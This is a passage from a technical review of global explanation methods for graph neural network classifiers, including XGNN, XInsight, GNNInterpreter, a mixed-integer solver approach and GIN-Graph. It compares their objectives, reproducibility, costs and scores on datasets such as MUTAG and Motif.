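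Wang and Shen could not reproduce the Is_Acyclic result. They trained their own classifier on the same dataset and spent a long time tuning XGNN, but it never produced a graph with more than two nodes for either class. The classifier gave XGNN's "cyclic" graphs an average probability of 0.076 for that class, compared with 0.143 for random graphs of about the same size as the dataset's. XGNN's search missed much better graphs, such as the cyclic ones found by Wang and Shen's own method, GNNInterpreter, which averaged 0.999 on the same classifier.

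However, XGNN was explaining a different network this time. Yuan and colleagues' classifier had two message-passing layers and mean pooling. Wang and Shen used four layers and maximum pooling, because a small local pattern can decide whether a graph is cyclic. They also tried to test XGNN on the original classifier, but they could not load its trained weights because Yuan and colleagues had released them without the code that defines the network. XGNN can therefore fail on an accurate classifier, but the experiment does not show that the original result was wrong.

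The roll-back may explain part of the failure. If a single edge scores about 0.076 for "cyclic", XGNN keeps it only if the finished graphs average at least 0.924, which is unlikely before the generator has learned anything. This does not explain the failure for "acyclic", where the tiny graphs scored 0.927 and an average of 0.073 would have been enough for the search to continue. Something else in the code or settings probably contributed.

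XGNN has also failed on classifiers with mean pooling, so maximum pooling cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and Shen used the mean in their classifiers for Motif and Shape, and they report that XGNN gave no acceptable results on either, though they do not show the graphs. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, also used the mean for BAMultiShapes, a synthetic dataset of random graphs with houses, grids and wheels attached. One class contains graphs with exactly two of these three shapes, and the other contains graphs with one shape, all three or none. For the second class, XGNN could not find any graph with a probability of 0.5 or more. Yet the classifier had correctly placed every training graph without a shape in that class, so such graphs are easy to find in the data.

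Azzolin and colleagues made few changes to XGNN's settings, to avoid building in knowledge of the answer, and they note that the official code is tailored to mutagenicity data. Their test therefore shows how XGNN performs with little tuning. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, tuned XGNN thoroughly and still had trouble. They used IMDB-Binary, in which each graph links actors who appeared in films together and the classes are romance and action. For romance, XGNN's graphs never exceeded a class probability of 0.8. For action, XGNN never got beyond a single node, as one would expect if the roll-back kept undoing the first edge.

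XGNN did much better on MUTAG. Wang and Shen generated 1,000 graphs for each class and obtained average probabilities of 0.986 for "mutagenic" and 0.991 for "non-mutagenic". Xuanyuan and colleagues also obtained high scores, but their "mutagenic" graphs lacked the carbon rings that Yuan and colleagues had found. All three groups were comparing XGNN with their own new methods, so they had little incentive to make it work. Even so, the failures on several datasets suggest that XGNN needs considerable adjustment for each new task.

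XGNN also cannot generate edge features, so Wang and Shen could not use it on Cyclicity, where the classes depend on edge colour. Its rollouts take a lot of computation because each new edge requires ten more graphs, which is partly why XGNN is slower than GNNInterpreter. *MAGE* (2024), which introduces a method for molecules, reports that XGNN ran out of memory on one of the paper's six datasets.

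### Sampling many graphs instead of seeking the best

A policy gradient pushes the generator towards the sequence of edges with the highest reward. But a classifier may put very different graphs in the same class, as the density classifier does with rings and complete graphs. To show more of this variety, *XInsight* (Laird, Madushanka and colleagues, 2023) replaces XGNN's training method with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to generate objects with probabilities proportional to their rewards. An object with twice the reward of another appears twice as often.

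*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets to propose varied candidate drugs. The method had to account for the fact that the same graph can usually be built in several orders. Suppose we start with a carbon atom and attach an oxygen or a nitrogen to it in each of two steps. The possible results are O–C–O, O–C–N and N–C–N. If their rewards are 1, 2 and 1, sampling in proportion to reward should produce O–C–N half the time. But O–C–N can be built in two ways, oxygen first or nitrogen first, while each of the others can be built in only one. A method that treats every building order as a separate outcome therefore gives the three graphs weights of 1, 4 and 1, so O–C–N appears two-thirds of the time. Larger molecules have far more building orders, and Bengio and colleagues show that this bias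 can grow exponentially with size.

A GFlowNet avoids the bias by treating the building process as a network of pipes. In the example, four units of flow enter at the carbon, and two go to C–O and two to C–N. Each of these splits its flow evenly, so O–C–O and N–C–N receive one unit each, while O–C–N receives two, one from C–O and one from C–N. The flow into every unfinished graph equals the flow out of it, and the flow into every finished graph equals its reward. If the generator chooses each step in proportion to the flow, the finished graphs appear in proportion to their rewards.

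XInsight learns these probabilities by minimising the trajectory balance loss:

L = (log [Z · ΠP_F / (R · ΠP_B)])²

Z is a learned estimate of the total flow, and R is the reward of the finished graph. P_F is the probability of each building step, and P_B is the probability of each step when taking the graph apart. Π multiplies these probabilities over all the steps. For O–C–N built with oxygen first, the numerator is 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. When the graph is taken apart, the nitrogen comes off first with probability ½ and the oxygen then comes off with probability 1, so the denominator is 2 × ½ × 1 = 1. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so there is no error.

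XInsight can add the same edges as XGNN, but it can also choose to stop. It calculates the reward only when the graph is finished and never undoes a step, so a low-scoring first edge does not block the search. The reward is α times the probability of the target class, or 0 if the classifier predicts another class. A reward of 0 would make the loss infinite, but the training procedure that Laird and colleagues print avoids this by using the plain probability instead.

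XInsight multiplies every reward by a constant α to magnify it, but this does not change how often one graph appears relative to another. With two classes, the classifier gives every rewarded graph a probability between 0.5 and 1 of belonging to the class, so the highest-scoring graph can appear at most twice as often as the lowest-scoring one. An ideally trained XInsight would therefore sample almost evenly from all the graphs that the classifier puts in the class.

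Of the connected graphs with at most five nodes, 23 contain a cycle. The density classifier gives a score of 0.73 to the eight with exactly one cycle and almost 1 to the other fifteen. About one sample in ten would be a simple ring, and about one in twenty would be the complete graph on five nodes. A user who drew 16 graphs would have roughly an even chance of seeing that complete graph. The sample would show the range of graphs in the class well, but it would show less clearly what raises the score most.

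Bengio and colleagues describe how to shift this balance by raising the reward to a power. With a fourth power, which they used in one experiment, the complete graph would appear about 3.5 times as often as any particular ring, instead of 1.4 times. Laird and colleagues do not use a power.

The evidence that GFlowNets produce more variety comes from drug design. Bengio and colleagues found that the 1,000 best molecules from a GFlowNet had an average similarity to one another of 0.44, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.62 for those from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Laird and colleagues do not measure the variety of their explanation graphs. XGNN's generator also draws edges at random, and Wang and Shen used it to generate 1,000 graphs for each MUTAG class, but Laird and colleagues argue that a direct comparison is impossible because XGNN generates only one explanation.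 *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduced a method for explaining individual predictions three months before XInsight appeared, although Laird and colleagues claim that XInsight was the first use of a GFlowNet to explain graph networks. A later method, DGX, also generates a set of distinct graphs for each class and lets users add constraints, according to *GCFX* (2026).

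Laird and colleagues first tested XInsight on a classifier that separates cyclic from acyclic graphs. They trained the classifier on 2,405 synthetic graphs of their own, and it reached 99.58% accuracy. They show 16 generated graphs, eight with cycles and eight without, which confirms that XInsight can generate graphs for a chosen class. But the classifier had the same pooling and starting features as Yuan and colleagues' network, so it could also have learned a density rule.

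Their second experiment used a MUTAG classifier with 89% accuracy. XInsight generated 16 compounds, and Laird and colleagues identified five groups among them by projecting their graph embeddings onto a two-dimensional map. They then calculated each compound's lipophilicity, or tendency to dissolve in fats, which is essentially the hydrophobicity that Debnath and colleagues had linked to mutagenicity in 1991. The groups differed in lipophilicity, and the generated mutagenic compounds were generally more lipophilic than the non-mutagenic ones. However, one group that the classifier labeled mutagenic had low lipophilicity. Laird and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be wrong about such compounds or may be responding to another property.

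This kind of analysis requires a set of graphs, and it raised a specific question about the classifier. But 16 compounds are very few for five groups, and the mapping method used only two neighbours per compound, a setting that can easily split a small sample into apparent clusters. The classifier also labelled another of the groups non-mutagenic. If Laird and colleagues trained XInsight only for the mutagenic class, as their description suggests, those compounds should have received no reward and rarely appeared.

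To check the link with lipophilicity, they drew 16 real compounds from each MUTAG class. The mutagenic ones had an average lipophilicity of 4.14 and the others 2.18, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001). But this comparison used the true labels and didn't involve the classifier, so it confirms a relationship chemists already knew about but doesn't show whether the classifier relies on it. The classifier could be responding to the number of carbon rings, for instance, which also tends to raise lipophilicity. Separating the two would require pairs of molecules with the same rings but different lipophilicity.

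## Optimising edge probabilities by gradient ascent

GNNInterpreter, which Wang and Shen presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, starts with a fixed set of nodes and assigns each pair a probability of being joined by an edge. Gradient ascent then adjusts all the probabilities together until graphs drawn from them score highly for the target class. The method does not build a graph step by step or train a second network, but it requires more from the classifier than XGNN does. It needs the gradient of the logit, the graph embedding, and message-passing code that accepts edge values between 0 and 1.

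### From coin tosses to fractional edges

Each possible edge is a separate toss of a weighted coin that lands on "edge" with probability θ. The method stores θ as a number ω that can take any value:

θ = sigmoid(ω) = 1/(1 + e^(−ω))

An ω of 0 gives a probability θ of 0.5, and an ω of 2 gives 0.88. θ stays between 0 and 1 however far an update moves ω. Node types work similarly, with one probability for each type of atom, and so do edge types. All the draws are independent, so the probability of a whole graph is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

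A tiny change in ω almost never changes the outcome of a particular coin toss, so the gradient of the outcome is 0 almost everywhere, and gradient ascent can't use it. GNNInterpreter gets around this with an approximation that Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) worked out in *The Concrete Distribution*.

To toss the coin, a computer can draw a random number ε evenly from 0 to 1 and include the edge if ε is greater than 1 − θ, which happens with probability θ. Taking the log odds of both sides does not change which side is larger, so the condition becomes

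log ε − log(1 − ε) > log(1 − θ) − log θ

The right-hand side equals −ω. The edge is therefore present exactly when

ω + log ε − log(1 − ε) > 0

All the randomness is now in ε, and ω is simply added to it. What still blocks the gradient is the sudden jump from "no edge" to "edge" at zero. Maddison and colleagues replace the jump with a steep but smooth curve:

ã = sigmoid((ω + log ε − log(1 − ε))/τ)

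The result ã is a fractional edge. The temperature τ sets how steep the curve is, and as τ approaches 0, the fractional edge turns back into an ordinary coin toss. Wang and Shen use τ = 0.2 throughout. The table shows three draws for an edge with ω = 2, where the coin lands on "edge" if ε is above 0.12. The last column gives the slope of ã with respect to ω, ã(1 − ã)/τ.

| ε | ω + log ε − log(1 − ε) | Ordinary coin | Fractional edge ã | Slope |
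|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | −0.94 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Most draws give a value close to 0 or 1. Only about 9% fall between 0.1 and 0.9 when ω = 2, and about 22% when ω = 0. But the value changes by far the fastest with ω in those few draws, so most of the gradient comes from graphs with fractional edges, which were absent from the classifier's training data. A lower temperature would make such edges rarer, but the gradient would be noisier because it would depend on fewer draws.

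Maddison and colleagues show that rounding ã to 0 or 1 gives each value with exactly the same probability as the original coin flip. However, the gradients computed with ã are biased estimates of the gradients for whole edges. Maddison and colleagues advise summing over all outcomes where feasible, but here there are far too many possible graphs.

To sample a node's type, the method adds a random number −log(−log ε) to the logarithm of each type's probability, divides the sums by τ and applies a softmax. Suppose an atom is carbon with probability 0.6, nitrogen with 0.3 and oxygen with 0.1, and the three draws of ε are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. With τ = 0.2, the sampled atom is about 0.90 nitrogen and 0.10 carbon. Over many samples, the fraction in which each type has the largest value matches that type's probability.

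Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, had already used independent coins and the same fractional edges for instance-level explanations. In their method, the coins determine which edges of a given molecule are kept, and a small network predicts each ω from the vectors of the edge's two nodes. GNNInterpreter has no input graph, so every pair of nodes has a coin and gradient ascent adjusts each ω directly.

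### The objective and the penalties

For a graph G, Wang and Shen maximise

S_c(G) + μ · cos(h(G), h̄_c)

S_c is the logit of the target class c, h(G) is the graph embedding, and h̄_c is the average embedding of the class's training graphs. The weight μ is 10 for MUTAG, where graphs must follow chemical rules, and 1 for the other datasets.

Several penalties also apply. Two of them, on the absolute values of ω and on their squares, keep the edge probabilities from getting too close to 0 or 1 too early. The average slope of an edge is roughly θ(1 − θ), which is 0.105 at ω = 2 but only 0.0025 at ω = 6, so an edge that reached 6 by accident would hardly change again.

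The size penalty uses the sum of all the θ values, which is the expected number of edges, and compares it with a budget B:

[log(1 + e^(Σθ − B))]²

With a budget of 10, this is about 0.02 for 8 expected edges, 0.5 for 10 and 4.5 for 12. Above 12, it grows roughly with the square of the excess.

A connectivity penalty compares the probabilities of edges that share a node, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Two such edges with probabilities of 0.9 each add nothing to the penalty, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 add 1.76. The penalty is meant to make an edge likely when its neighbours are likely. This encourages connected graphs only indirectly, because a graph with no edges also has a penalty of zero. Wang and Shen set the penalty's weight to zero for five of the 13 classes in their main results.

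The full procedure is short:

1. Compute the average embedding of the class's training graphs, and choose starting values for the edge and type parameters.
2. Draw ten fractional graphs and run the classifier on each.
3. Average the ten values of the objective, subtract the penalties, and move every parameter a step in the direction that raises the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops improving.
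5. Toss ordinary coins with the final probabilities to get graphs with whole edges.

In 2024, Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues, in *[Re] Gnninterpreter*, repeated the experiments with the public code and found two features that Wang and Shen do not describe. The code lowers the weight of the size penalty until the class probability reaches 0.9, then raises it. It also stops early once the graph is small enough and its class probability is high enough.

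GNNInterpreter changes all the edges together, so it doesn't get stuck at the first edge, as XGNN can. On the density classifier with five nodes, setting every θ to 0.5 at the start gives each node about two neighbours. Almost any increase in an edge's probability then raises the logit, so all ten probabilities climb towards 1 and the search reaches the complete graph. Only a tight enough budget would stop it sooner.

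### Independent coins

Wang and Shen argue that the independence assumption applies only to the final draw. During training, each gradient passes back through the classifier's message passing, which mixes information from neighbouring nodes, so the update to one edge depends on the current state of the others. The probabilities therefore develop in a coordinated way, even though each edge is sampled separately. This matters because independence looks like a poor assumption for molecules, where an oxygen atom makes sense only if it is bonded to something. Wang and Shen also wanted the search to determine the number of edges, so they did not use the common random graph model that fixes this number in advance.

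The argument is sound as far as the best score is concerned, and one can put it more strongly. If every other coin stays fixed, the expected score of whole-edge graphs is

θ · (average score with the edge) + (1 − θ) · (average score without it)

The expected score is linear in θ, so moving θ to whichever of 0 or 1 scores better never lowers it. Repeating this for every edge and node type gives a single graph that scores at least as well as the original mixture. Without the penalties, sampling edges and node types independently can therefore score as well as any other distribution over graphs of the same size.

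Independent edge probabilities cannot represent a choice between alternatives. Suppose a class requires exactly one of two edges. If each edge is sampled with θ = 0.5, the graph meets this requirement only half the time, and otherwise contains both edges or neither. The search has to settle on one of the two edges, so a single run shows little of the variety that XInsight looks for. Wang and Shen suggest running the method several times from different starting values to find other patterns.

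Even when training has coordinated the edges, the final draw can still omit one that a motif needs, because the penalties on ω keep the probabilities slightly below 1. If the motif needs ten edges and each has a probability of 0.99, all ten appear together only about 90% of the time.

### Scores on the original datasets

For each class, Wang and Shen drew 1,000 explanation graphs and averaged the softmax probability that the classifier gave the target class. They did the same for 1,000 random graphs with the dataset's average number of nodes.

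| Dataset | Class | Average probability | Standard deviation | Random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.068 |
| MUTAG | Non-mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.932 |
| Cyclicity | Red-Cyclic | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| Cyclicity | Green-Cyclic | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Cyclicity | Acyclic | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.962 |
| Motif | House | 0.918 | 0.268 | 0.000 |
| Motif | House-X | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
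| Motif | Complete-4 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Motif | Complete-5 | 0.998 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Shape | Lollipop | 0.742 | 0.360 | 0.214 |
| Shape | Wheel | 0.989 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Shape | Grid | 0.996 | 0.032 | 0.151 |
| Shape | Star | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Most of these averages are very high, and for the Motif classes they are far above what random graphs achieve. The results for "non-mutagenic" and "Acyclic" mean much less, since random graphs also score above 0.9 on those classes.

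The standard deviations suggest that in the weaker cases some graphs failed completely. If 92% of the House graphs scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the standard deviation would be 0.27, almost exactly the reported figure. For House-X, a single complete failure in 1,000 graphs would produce the reported 0.032. According to Vasilcoiu and colleagues, all 1,000 graphs for a class came from one trained set of probabilities, so the failures are probably random draws that left out one of the motif's edges. Because the graphs share a single training run, a standard deviation of zero does not show that a second run would succeed, and results do vary between random seeds.

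Many of the Lollipop graphs, by contrast, must have had intermediate scores, because an all-or-nothing pattern with an average of 0.742 would have a larger standard deviation, 0.44. Wang and Shen consider 0.742 reasonable because guessing among five classes would give 0.2. But the classifier identifies real lollipops well, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.969, so graphs with much higher scores exist. Difficulty in classifying lollipops does not explain the result, because the classifier's F1 score was slightly lower for Grid, where GNNInterpreter reached 0.996.

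A high probability shows that the search worked, but the graph may still break the rule that defines its class. Wang and Shen show graphs for House-X and Complete-4 that have a probability of 1 but don't match the motif, and they went on to test whether the network uses a looser rule. The mismatch is even clearer in a sixth dataset, ColorConsistency, whose nodes are red, green or blue. In its Consistent class, each edge must have the colour that its two end nodes make when mixed as light, such as yellow between red and green. The classifier was 99.63% accurate, and GNNInterpreter's graphs for this class had an average probability of 0.968. Yet the graph that Wang and Shen show for the class has edges of the wrong colour, so its true label is Inconsistent. They conclude that the classifier may not detect a few wrong edges.

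### Cost compared with XGNN

GNNInterpreter passes a message between every pair of nodes in a fractional graph, so Wang and Shen estimate that a graph with N nodes takes about N² operations. With K graphs in each iteration and T iterations, the total is about TKN².

XGNN adds up to M edges one at a time. For each edge, it runs R rollouts, each of which may add up to M more edges, and each of those additions takes about M operations. The total over T training episodes is therefore about TRM³ operations. For a graph with 20 nodes and 20 edges, and with K and R both equal to 10, one GNNInterpreter iteration takes about 4,000 units of work and one XGNN episode about 80,000.

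The comparison is incomplete because T counts iterations in one formula and episodes in the other, and the two methods may need different numbers of them. The measured times are more informative. On one processor core, GNNInterpreter took an average of 12 seconds per MUTAG class and XGNN took 128. On Is_Acyclic, GNNInterpreter took 20 seconds and XGNN took 45, although XGNN's graphs never had more than two nodes. GNNInterpreter's slowest dataset was Motif, at 83 seconds per class.

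Vasilcoiu and colleagues confirmed that GNNInterpreter was faster than XGNN on MUTAG, taking 0.79 seconds against 38.83. Gaines and colleagues found the speed advantage less consistent when they ran both methods on their own classifiers with limits of five to eight nodes. For the non-mutagenic class, GNNInterpreter took 6 to 10 seconds and XGNN took 9 to 14. But for romance films in IMDB-Binary with a limit of six nodes, GNNInterpreter took 130 seconds and XGNN took 29.

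None of these figures include the time needed to choose settings, so the 12 seconds cover only the last step of the work. Wang and Shen searched over combinations of penalty weights for each class and chose size-penalty weights ranging from 1 for Lollipop to 10,000 for Complete-4. XGNN needs tuning too, so the omitted tuning time does not cancel the difference in time between the methods.

### The similarity term, with and without

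Wang and Shen's evidence for the cosine term is that the NO2 groups disappeared from their mutagenic explanation graphs when they left it out.

Vasilcoiu and colleagues repeated this test with the published settings. They ran the search with the term (μ = 10) and without it (μ = 0) from each of 20 random seeds. For 19 seeds, the two runs gave the same graphs and logits. For the remaining seed, the search without the term failed to reach the mutagenic class. Even with the term, the mutagenic graphs they generated resembled neither real molecules in the dataset nor the graphs Wang and Shen published.

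One possible reason is that the similarity term hardly varies. A cosine cannot exceed 1, and even Yue and colleagues' two meaningless graphs had values above 0.9. If most graphs that the search visits have values between 0.9 and 1, a term with a weight of 10 changes the objective by at most 1 from one graph to another. The logit has no upper limit, and on Gaines and colleagues' MUTAG classifier, GNNInterpreter's eight-node graphs reached an average mutagenic logit of 41.5. With logits that large, the similarity term would rarely affect the result of the search.

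The original comparison used so few graphs that different random starts could explain the missing NO2. The twenty matched pairs are better evidence, although the code had changed since the first experiments and may now behave differently. The term probably does little for MUTAG with these settings. None of GNNInterpreter's other penalties concern chemistry, so nothing in the method has been shown to make its graphs chemically realistic.

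### Searching for a guaranteed maximum

Unlike gradient ascent and reinforcement learning, the solver that Gaines and colleagues use can prove that no better graph of a given size exists, as long as linear constraints can describe every layer of the network. Their work builds on *Mixed-integer Optimisation of Graph Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Molecular Design* (McDonald, Tsay and colleagues, 2023), which encoded trained graph networks in this way to search for new molecules.

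Message passing is the awkward part, because it multiplies an unknown edge a by an unknown node value x, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. If x is known to lie between −M and M, a new variable e can stand for the product under these constraints:

−Ma ≤ e ≤ Ma

x − M(1 − a) ≤ e ≤ x + M(1 − a)

When a is 0, the first line forces e to be 0. When a is 1, the second forces e to equal x. When a is between 0 and 1, the constraints are loose. With x = 3, M = 10 and a = 0.5, e can be anything from −2 to 5, so half an edge can pass on a larger value than a whole one. The solver's upper bound, which comes from graphs with fractional edges, can therefore be far too high. Lowering M to 4 restricts e to between 1 and 2, so Gaines and colleagues calculate the tightest limits they can for each layer before the search starts.

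The network's activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with 0. Each unit that uses it needs an extra binary variable to record whether its input is positive. For eight nodes, that means up to 264 such variables in the Is_Acyclic classifier and 792 in the MUTAG classifier, in addition to those for edges and atom types. Extra constraints rule out most copies of the same graph with its nodes numbered differently, which the solver would otherwise spend time on.

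The table gives the average time in seconds to find the best graph and prove it is the best. Gaines and colleagues stopped every run after two hours, or 7,200 seconds. NCI1 is a set of 3,847 molecules tested against a line of lung tumour cells.

| Classifier and class | 5 nodes | 6 nodes | 7 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is_Acyclic, cyclic | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Is_Acyclic, acyclic | 5.0 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 144 |
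| Shape, Lollipop | 3.3 | 9.3 | 84.9 | 396 |
| MUTAG, mutagenic | 644 | 2,345 | 2,838 | 6,685 |
| MUTAG, non-mutagenic | 4,093 | time limit | time limit | time limit |
| NCI1, both classes | time limit | time limit | time limit | time limit |

Gaines and colleagues write that they could prove almost none of their MUTAG graphs optimal, but the times for the mutagenic class suggest that many of those runs did finish. Either way, the method is practical up to about eight nodes for networks with fewer than 1,000 parameters, and up to five or six for the MUTAG classifier, which has 5,770. Nitrobenzene, with nine atoms, is larger than any graph generated in these experiments. But the size of the training graphs does not matter. The method also worked on a classifier of Reddit discussions whose graphs average 430 nodes.

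Within that range, a guaranteed maximum can show whether the search or the classifier caused a poor explanation. On the Shape classifier, GNNInterpreter's eight-node graphs for Lollipop had an average lollipop logit of −2.6 and a grid logit of 1.1, so the classifier scored them higher as grids. The solver found an eight-node graph with a lollipop logit of 7.2 and no other class logit above −3.1. The classifier can therefore recognise a small lollipop, but GNNInterpreter failed to find one, at least with the published settings that Gaines and colleagues used.

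For the mutagenic class, GNNInterpreter's smaller margin between the two class logits came from its choice of objective rather than from poor optimisation. With eight nodes, its average mutagenic logit was 41.5, higher than the solver's 34.0. But the solver maximises the margin, and its graph had a non-mutagenic logit of −59.0, compared with −21.2 for GNNInterpreter. The margins were therefore 93 for the solver and 63 for GNNInterpreter.

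For the cyclic class of Is_Acyclic, the solver returned the complete graph at every size from five to eight nodes and proved it optimal. This result is consistent with a network that measures density or one that counts cycles, because the complete graph maximises both.

For the mutagenic class, the solver again returned a complete graph, this time made entirely of carbon, with no nitrogen or oxygen. At eight nodes, every carbon has seven bonds, which is chemically impossible. Gaines and colleagues imposed no chemical rules, although a limit on each atom's bonds would add only one linear constraint per atom.

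## Training a generator on real graphs

Three methods train a neural network on the dataset to generate realistic graphs and steer it towards the class to explain. This avoids impossible molecules like the solver's all-carbon graph without handwritten rules. The methods differ mainly in when they use the classifier. GIN-Graph uses it while training the generator, D4Explainer uses it at every step of building a graph, and DiGNNExplainer uses it only to choose among finished graphs.

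### How GIN-Graph trains its generator

GIN-Graph, by Yue and colleagues, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into a graph. The discriminator, D, scores how real a graph looks. D is trained to give real graphs higher scores than generated ones, while the generator is trained to produce graphs that D scores highly. GIN-Graph adds the classifier as a third network, with fixed weights.

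The generator outputs probabilities for all edges and node types at once. If edges have types, each pair of nodes gets one probability per type and another for "no edge". GIN-Graph then samples a graph using the same kind of approximation as Wang and Shen's GNNInterpreter, which lets gradients pass through the random sampling.

GNNInterpreter ends with a single set of probabilities, so it has to choose one of two alternative edges. GIN-Graph's probabilities depend on z, so its generator can learn to make one edge almost certain for half the values of z and the other almost certain for the rest.

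The generator minimises the average over z of

−D(g) − λ log P_c(g)

where g is the generated graph, P_c is the softmax probability of the target class, and λ is a weight. The discriminator minimises the average of

D(g) − D(x) + α(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

where x is a real graph and x̂ is a random blend of a real and a generated graph. The last term, with weight α, keeps the slope of D close to 1. Without it, the discriminator could lower its loss indefinitely by scaling up its scores.

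The class term, −log P_c, is large only when the classifier gives the generated graphs a low probability of being in the class. It is 4.6 at a probability of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99. Once the generated graphs are in the class, further changes come mostly from the discriminator, unless λ is very large, so the classifier may have little influence on the explanation of its default class. For example, the average random graph would have a class term of only about 0.07 for "non-mutagenic" on Wang and Shen's MUTAG network.

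Yue and colleagues do not say whether the discriminator's real graphs come from the whole dataset or only from the target class. If they come only from the target class, the generator could learn to produce typical mutagens even with λ = 0, when the classifier has no effect.

### What the validation score measures

Yue and colleagues' two meaningless graphs had shown that a high class probability and a high embedding similarity are not enough. GNNInterpreter's limit on the number of edges can exclude the nearly complete graph but not the path-like one. Their validation score, v = ∛(s · p · d), therefore combines similarity s and probability p with a degree score:

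d = exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²))

Here x is the graph's number of edges per node, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for the class. The table shows the score for three possible explanations of the non-mutagenic class in MUTAG, calculated with assumed values of s and p.

| Graph | x | s | p | d | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nodes, 24 edges | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Path of 10 nodes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.000004 | 0.015 |
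| Any connected graph with exactly one ring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.024 | 0.29 |

The score does rule out the path, despite the path's perfect probability. But nitrobenzene's upper limit of 0.29 applies to every molecule with a single ring, whatever its size, because such a molecule has as many edges as nodes.

The score also depends much more on density than on the classifier. Lowering the probability from 1 to 0.5 multiplies v by 0.79. Moving x 0.052 away from the class average has the same effect, and a single bond changes x by that much in a molecule of 19 atoms. A high validation score therefore mostly means that a graph has a typical number of edges.

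### Pruning the training graphs

In the Motif dataset, the pattern that defines a class has four or five nodes, while the graphs have 57 on average. A generator trained to imitate whole graphs will also reproduce the other 50 or so nodes. GIN-Graph's explanations for Motif initially had a dense part, which corresponded to the motif, attached to a sparse part that resembled the rest of the training graphs.

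Yue and colleagues call such explanations global and call those that show only a small pattern local. They measure the difference with k = 1 − b/a, where b is the number of nodes in the explanation and a is the average number of nodes per graph in the dataset. If b is larger than a, k is 0. In Motif, a five-node House has a k of 0.91.

The method prunes the training graphs to get local explanations before training the generator. Each attempt removes a fixed fraction of the nodes and runs the classifier on the rest. Pruning stops after a set number of successful or failed attempts. The rule printed in the paper counts an attempt as successful if the class probability falls, which would tend to remove the motif first. The pruned graphs kept their motifs, so the code probably does the reverse.

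Removing a tenth of the nodes at a time, with a limit of 20 successes and 20 failures, was enough to make the motifs prominent. If each success removes a tenth of the remaining nodes, 20 successes would leave about seven of the original 57 nodes. Even a limit of 50 successes and 50 failures never produced a motif without extra nodes.

Yue and colleagues first checked that the Motif classifier needed the motifs. Its accuracy was at least 99% on each of the four motif classes, but when they deleted the motifs, it fell to 0.17% for House and to zero for the other three. A classifier that used a looser pattern, such as any dense cluster of five nodes, would have failed in the same way.

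They also plotted the embeddings of bare motifs alongside those of whole graphs, and the motifs lay far from every class. This may explain why GNNInterpreter has difficulty with Motif, since its similarity term favours graphs near the class average and the correct motif is not near that average. After pruning, the motifs lay closer to their classes.

On Motif, the pruned graphs already consist largely of motifs, so GIN-Graph's generator could succeed in producing a House simply by imitating them. The classifier helped choose those graphs, so the House is relevant to it, but the evidence for this comes from pruning individual graphs rather than from the generator.

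On MUTAG, pruning tended to keep NO2 groups but sometimes broke carbon rings, leaving explanations that no longer looked like real compounds. Yue and colleagues therefore used pruning only for Motif and Cyclicity in their main experiments.

### GIN-Graph and GNNInterpreter compared

Yue and colleagues ran GIN-Graph and GNNInterpreter on the same classifiers. They tried 1,000 combinations of settings for GNNInterpreter and allowed it up to twice GIN-Graph's training time. For GIN-Graph, they changed only the maximum number of nodes, λ, the learning rate and the batch size between datasets. They generated 100 graphs with it in each of ten runs. They chose the graphs to display by eye, using what they knew about the datasets. The table gives the average validation scores of the 10 and 100 highest-scoring graphs.

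| Dataset | Class | Top 10, GIN-Graph | Top 10, GNNInterpreter | Top 100, GIN-Graph | Top 100, GNNInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Mutagenic | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.876 | 0.417 |
| MUTAG | Non-mutagenic | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.751 | 0.675 |
| Shape | Lollipop | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.924 | 0.782 |
| Shape | Wheel | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.765 | 0.486 |
| Shape | Grid | 0.998 | 0.981 | 0.969 | 0.671 |
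| Shape | Star | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.986 | 0.323 |
| Motif | House | 0.970 | 0.119 | 0.748 | 0.012 |
| Motif | House-X | 0.934 | 0.090 | 0.675 | 0.009 |
| Motif | Complete-4 | 0.914 | 0.150 | 0.704 | 0.141 |
| Motif | Complete-5 | 0.813 | 0.477 | 0.698 | 0.049 |
| Cyclicity | Red-Cyclic | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.606 | 0.260 |
| Cyclicity | Green-Cyclic | 0.007 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Cyclicity | Acyclic | 0.004 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

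GIN-Graph scored higher in almost every comparison, although GNNInterpreter's ten best Wheel graphs scored slightly better. Some of GIN-Graph's advantage comes from the validation score itself, which rewards resemblance to the data, because the discriminator trains GIN-Graph's generator to produce graphs that resemble the data. GNNInterpreter's objective discourages too many edges but doesn't favour a typical number of them.

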